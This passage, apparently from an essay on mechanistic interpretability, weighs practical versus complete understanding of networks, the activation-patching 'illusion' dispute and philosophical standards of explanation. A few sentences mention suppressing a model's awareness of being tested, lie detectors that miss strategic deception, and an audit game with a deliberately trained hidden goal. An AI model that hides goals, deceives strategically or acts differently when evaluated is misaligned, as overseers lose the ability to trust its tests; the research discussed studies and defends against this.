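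Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The prospects for completely understanding large models are poor at present. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and worked on both the modular-addition and group-multiplication networks, once hoped for a complete understanding. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

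### Using findings from one network in another

A mechanism found in one network can serve as a hypothesis about another, although the sceptic is right that we can't simply assume it exists there. Testing a hypothesis is usually easier than coming up with one. For example, a researcher who knows about name-mover heads in GPT-2 can look for them in Pythia and ablate the candidates.

Researchers can sometimes tell which networks are likely to share a strategy before studying any of them closely. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up to the experiment with 100 BERT models, in which Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by whether blending their weights kept the error low. The resulting groups were almost the same as those based on accuracy on a broader set of questions, which includes the subject-object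 swaps and in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. Blending two models that had learned some grammar kept the error low, as did blending two that mostly compared words, but blending one of each did not.

How well a finding transfers also depends on how detailed it is. In the bracket experiment, a quarter of the tracking heads of one type switched to attending to the opposite positions on unfamiliar strings, so an exact description of how such a head behaves on familiar strings would not hold for other inputs, even in the same network. The coarser claim that a model with a tracking head tends to follow the nesting rule held across many models. Describing only the function on the training data would have been too coarse, because every model computed the same one.

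### Practical results or full understanding?

Researchers disagree about which purposes to pursue because different purposes require different amounts of understanding. Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It was disappointed by the field's progress towards full explanations and lists self-repair among the obstacles. It now works on problems it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

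The team recommends that researchers measure progress on a proxy task, which gives clear feedback now and stands in for a goal they can't yet study directly. For example, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested is a proxy for doing the same in more capable future models. The team also recommends trying simple methods first.

The team's main example of what goes wrong otherwise is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activations, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement in accuracy was. The team learned more from testing whether classifiers built on these features worked better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. The features were useful, though, for discovering things researchers had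 not thought to look for.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network, and argues that mechanistic understanding helps most when hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. The unresolved Opus 4.6 result is a good example. A commenter objected that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it reflects so much of the world's detail. The commenter also considered a more modest aim, that a person with plenty of time could answer any specific question about the model. That would be enough for most of the purposes discussed here.

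Critics of the practical approach worry about its proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the DeepMind team but argues that it never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The team acknowledges this risk with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a test full of them but miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and rejects judging interpretability tools by a chosen practical measure.

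A proxy task can itself test understanding, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In one experiment that the DeepMind team cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. To succeed, the colleagues had to find out something true about the model, and a vague or merely convenient explanation would fail. The researchers could score the answers because they had chosen the goal, but this kind of scoring isn't available for a goal that a model acquires in ordinary training.

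## Which assumptions about explanation decide the question

Researchers who want practical results and researchers who want full understanding can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether anyone has explained a network, because they hold explanations to different standards, often without stating them. Whether they think a functional account unifies rival mechanisms similarly depends on what they want explained, which inputs and interventions they care about, what they think makes an explanation good, how much detail they expect, and whether they accept that several explanations can be correct.

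### What needs explaining

Suppose a network trained to add modulo 59 receives 16 and 15 and answers 31. Someone may want to know how this network got 31, why so many different networks get it right, or why training produces networks that add in this way.

Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, reviews philosophical distinctions between kinds of explanation. Wesley Salmon separated constitutive explanations, which show how a thing's parts produce its behavior, from etiological ones, which trace the events that led to that behavior. In his example, explaining the destruction of Hiroshima requires explaining both how a chain reaction works and how a plane came to drop the bomb. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice distinguish asking why something happens in one situation from asking why it happens in many different ones.

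Mechanists such as Craver mainly want constitutive explanations of particular systems. For them, a functional account does not unify rival mechanisms, and each network needs its own mechanistic explanation. The best objection is that separate explanations leave out whatever the networks have in common.

Batterman and Rice defend the more general question of why the details that differ between systems don't affect the behaviour the systems share. The fact that all the networks add correctly can't be the answer, because that is what needs explaining. As Shapiro's dilemma implies, a functional account unifies the networks only if it also describes some internal steps they share.

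The question about training has had less attention. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what networks learned, leaving much to study about how and why mechanisms form. The maximum-margin theorems are one attempt to answer that question. Such an account can cover networks with different mechanisms, but for the same reason it doesn't show how any particular network works.

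### Which inputs and which interventions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, urge researchers to specify a phenomenon precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation has to capture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this demand more formal. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network in answering a set of questions. Researchers have to state these questions, the weight each one gets, the forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors.

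"It adds modulo 59" is enough of an explanation if we only ask which answer the network scores highest, but it doesn't help answer questions about interventions on the neurons.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that illustrates the case for a wide range of interventions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex become active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. The first result alone could mean that each side recovers by itself. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

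The main objection to a wide range of interventions is that an intervention can disturb more than its target. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops the birds singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden loss also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Interventions on neural networks can likewise create activations that no ordinary input produces. Someone who wants to understand normal operation may reasonably ignore how the network behaves in those cases, unless they are also worried about deliberate tampering.

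Researchers can determine by experiment how a network responds to any intervention they can specify and carry out, but not which interventions people ought to care about.

### Depicting causes or answering questions

Craver holds the ontic view, on which a good explanation depicts the causal structure that actually produces a phenomenon, whether or not the explanation satisfies anyone. Salmon, whom Thompson quotes, separated an explanation's quality from whether it satisfies people because they can be satisfied with a defective explanation and dissatisfied with a sound one. Thompson adds that a true explanation sent by aliens would still be true even if no human could follow it.

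Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), instead treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which always has an implied contrast. "Why did the network answer 31?" may mean why it answered 31 rather than 32, or why 31 won by a narrow margin rather than a wide one. "It adds" answers the first question, but the second may require the Pizza formula. Peter Achinstein treated explaining as something a person does to make a thing understandable to an audience, so that the quality of an explanation depends partly on what the audience knows and wants.

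Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no real limit on what counts as a relevant answer. On his account, an astrologer could explain why President Kennedy died on a particular date by citing the positions of the planets. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem, since they can make any algorithm for a task seem relevant to any network that performs it.

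A pragmatic standard can still have limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports pragmatism but recommends also testing each method on networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained copy of BERT. A simple probe could predict to some extent, from the copy's activations, whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive. An explanation that works equally well for an untrained network can't answer a question about what the network learned from training.

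On the ontic view, it is hard to say which of a network's causal details belong in an explanation, because all of them are already available. Mechanists let the phenomenon determine which details are relevant, but people choose the phenomenon, so relevance still depends on their interests. Even so, a functional account is incomplete on the ontic view until someone finds the mechanism, whereas on the pragmatic view it may be all that a particular person needs.

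### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A dispute about swapping activations along a single direction shows why stating an aim matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such swaps can create an illusion of understanding. Their simplest example is a three-neuron network that copies a number. Neurons *h*₁ and *h*₃ hold the input, *h*₂ is always 0, and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

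Suppose a researcher thinks that *h*₁ + *h*₂ carries the number. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 but swaps in the value of *h*₁ + *h*₂ from a run on 5. The sum has to rise by 4, and the swap raises each neuron's activation by 2.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

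The output is 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ never changes in ordinary use. The swap used the variation in *h*₁ to switch on a dormant path through *h*₂, while the number normally travels through *h*₃. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in language models. Swapping activations along one of them made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although replacing all the activations in the same block of neurons had almost no effect on the answer.

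Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They criticized the check Makelov's team used to test whether a direction is faithful. The check discards the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeats the swap with the rest, and a faithful direction should keep its effect. But *h*₃, which both sides consider faithful, then raises the output only to 1.8.

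The counterexample is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescaled the remaining part to a standard length. Without rescaling, *h*₁ + *h*₂ gives an output of 2.6. With rescaling, *h*₃ and *h*₁ + *h*₂ both give 5, so the check cannot expose the false direction in this tiny network, though it may still be useful in larger ones.

The two teams' measurements for GPT-2 largely agree. Both teams looked for one direction that records which name comes first in the names task. Wu and colleagues found that swaps in the model's running total after one layer changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time. Swaps inside that layer's block of neurons did so only about 4% of the time, close to what Makelov's team had reported. Wu's team took the 4% to mean that nothing relevant was there. Makelov's team had relied on how much a swap reduced the correct name's lead.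 Swaps in the block of neurons reduced it by 46.7% on average, which can happen without changing the answer.

Much of the remaining conflict disappears once each side's aim is explicit. Makelov and colleagues distinguish changing a model's behaviour from finding what normally causes it. They accept using a dormant path to edit a fact, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had stored the fact there. Wu's team counts an explanation as faithful if it predicts the results of the interventions performed. A researcher can change the output through *h*₁ + *h*₂ even though the number normally travels through *h*₃. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 version of Makelov's paper.

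Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation of a network is hard to define, and that their verdict assumes neurons, heads and blocks are meaningful boundaries. The copying network can also be described in other coordinates, where it has two paths that normally cancel and a third that carries the number. Wu's team calls this a case of multiple abstraction. Makelov's team considers cancelling paths less plausible in real models, partly because it found similar directions even after giving a block of neurons random weights. More evidence of this kind could show how often training produces cancelling paths. But if two descriptions of the same weights predict the same result for every intervention, we can't determine by experiment which of them is real.

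### How much detail to keep

In 1945, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked that the best physical model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. This is a fair objection to the view that an explanation should include as much as possible. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed a rule for what to leave out. We start with an accurate causal model that implies the event, then remove or loosen every detail we can while the model still implies it. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. If a heavy ball breaks a window, for example, we remove the ball's colour and replace its exact weight with a range.

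In the first XOR network, the rule replaces the exact threshold of *q* with any value from 1 up to but not including 2. The rule also removes the difference between a Clock and a Pizza that both have enough circles, provided the event being explained is that 31 won. If the event is the size of the lead, the difference remains.

Without a further condition, the rule would make unification too easy. "The network counts the ones, or it checks for each mismatch" implies the right outputs for both XOR networks, but it only joins two explanations with "or". Strevens therefore requires cohesion: roughly, the cases an explanation covers must produce the event in causally similar ways. The two XOR networks seem to fail this requirement, as would a pair in which one network adds with waves and the other memorized the answers. There is a better case that the Clock and the Pizza meet it, because Zhong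 and colleagues found what look like hybrids of the two.

The best objection is that researchers have no agreed measure of causal similarity for neural networks. Experiments can show whether a detail affects a given output and whether training produces intermediate cases, but not how similar two mechanisms have to be before one explanation covers both. So Strevens's rule implies that an abstract account can unify some mechanisms, but that researchers have to study the mechanisms to find out which ones.

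### Can explanatory virtues pick a winner?

The dispute over the S5 networks led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to look for a general way to choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they list explanatory virtues, properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important for choosing between valid explanations:

- Simplicity, which may mean citing few entities, having a short description, or being computable by a short program.
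- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the explanation once its complexity counts against it.

To define the last of these, they score an explanation *E* by

log P(data | *E*) − complexity(*E*),

and call it hard to vary if no nearby explanation scores higher.

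These criteria can eliminate bad explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to a "straightforward explanation", a record of every step the network computes for an input. It is accurate and gives every cause, but it is very complex and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, because small changes to single weights usually don't affect performance.

The criteria are less helpful with functional accounts. "It adds modulo 59" is short, accurate and hard to vary, since changing 59 to 58 makes it false. If outputs are the only data, it should rank above both the Clock and the Pizza. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude it before applying the criteria, because their definition of mechanistic interpretability requires a valid explanation to give the causal steps.

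Their measure of unification doesn't help either. For data already observed, they compare the probability an explanation gives to all the data together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each item separately:

log [P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*xₙ* | *E*))].

Suppose someone thinks that a network computes either XOR or its exact opposite, with equal probability. Each of the four correct outputs then has a probability of ½, and the probability of all four together is also ½. The product of the four separate probabilities is 1/16, so the ratio of the joint probability to that product is 8, which gives a score of 3 bits. Under the explanation "It computes XOR", every output is certain, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. A bare list of the four outputs also scores 0, so this measure can't distinguish a unifying account from one that restates the data.

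Some rival explanations also tie, such as two circuits that differ only in which copy of a duplicated neuron they include. Other comparisons depend on the choice of measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanations can rank differently under different kinds of simplicity, and that researchers with different goals may weight the virtues differently.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make part of this more exact by treating explanation as an optimization problem, with measures of faithfulness and complexity. They also derive a condition under which compressing the description of a network gives people more concise explanations. Someone still has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for brevity. The shortest explanation also may not be the true one, and Thompson quotes a source that likens a fixed preference for simplicity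 to a broken thermometer that always reads zero.

### One explanation or several

If the virtues don't rule out all but one explanation, researchers can keep looking for the correct one or accept several. Many interpretability researchers assume that one correct explanation exists. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in talk of a network's "true" features and of carving networks at their joints. The assumption affects how researchers interpret results. For example, the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on its settings, which is a problem only if there is a single correct list.

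Williams and colleagues argue against that assumption. A neuron firing in the brain can be one step in a larger mechanism and also have its own mechanism, involving channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is the only correct one. Angela Potochnik defends a broader pluralism in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). On her view, a phenomenon is part of many causal patterns, and the pattern that explains it depends on what the researchers want to understand. There is some evidence that different levels are useful for networks too. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

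Physics has a good test case for pluralism, because there are two standard ways to derive the motion of a mass on a spring. Let *x* be the mass's position, *v* its velocity, *m* its mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Lagrangian mechanics starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy, ½*mv*² − ½*kx*², and leads to one equation about acceleration:

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*.

Hamiltonian mechanics starts from the sum of the two energies, written with momentum *p* instead of velocity, and leads to two equations about rates of change:

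d*x*/d*t* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −*kx*.

Replacing *p* with *m* d*x*/d*t* turns the second pair into the first equation. The two methods predict the same motion, even with a stiffer spring, so no experiment on the spring could favour one. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, but philosophers have argued about which is the better guide to what the world is like. Jill North favours the Hamiltonian version because she thinks it requires less structure, while Erik Curiel argues that classical mechanics is Lagrangian.

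Some explanations of networks are related in this way. For example, a fixed rule converts a description in terms of *P* + *Q* and *P* − *Q* into one in terms of *P* and *Q*, so both can be correct. But the Clock and the Pizza can't both be exactly right about the same circuit, because they predict different logits after some swaps. The strongest objection to pluralism is that it may tempt researchers to accept both explanations in such a case instead of doing the experiment.

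*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases in which many explanations fit the same observations from cases of redundancy, in which a network really has several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It recommends restricting the allowed forms of explanation in the first case and using more targeted interventions in the second. If the interventions reveal two working mechanisms, there can still be one correct account, as long as it includes both.

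### From assumptions to answers

The table combines these choices into positions that someone might hold. The last column separates what experiments could settle from what they could not.

| Assumptions | Does the functional account unify? | Is the mechanism still necessary? | What could experiments settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim is to explain winning answers on a fixed set of inputs, for someone who asks nothing else | It unifies the outputs but not the mechanisms | No | Whether the account fits those inputs, but not whether they are the right ones to care about |
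| The aim is to explain how one network works, including its response to internal interventions, by depicting real causes | No, it only restates what the network does | Yes | Most disputes between mechanisms that predict different results |
| The aim is to explain what many networks share, keeping only details that make a difference | Yes, if it includes causal steps that they share | Yes, to find those steps and any exceptions | Whether the networks share the steps, but not how similar the steps must be |
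| The aim is to explain why training produces such networks | It can, if combined with an account of training | Not always to explain the tendency, but yes to check what a given network learned | Whether training has the predicted results |
| There must be one correct explanation, even among those that predict the same results | No | Yes, but researchers may never identify it | Nothing that would choose between explanations with identical predictions |
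| Several explanations may stand, each judged by its purpose | For some purposes | For others | Whether an explanation serves its purpose, but not which purpose matters most |
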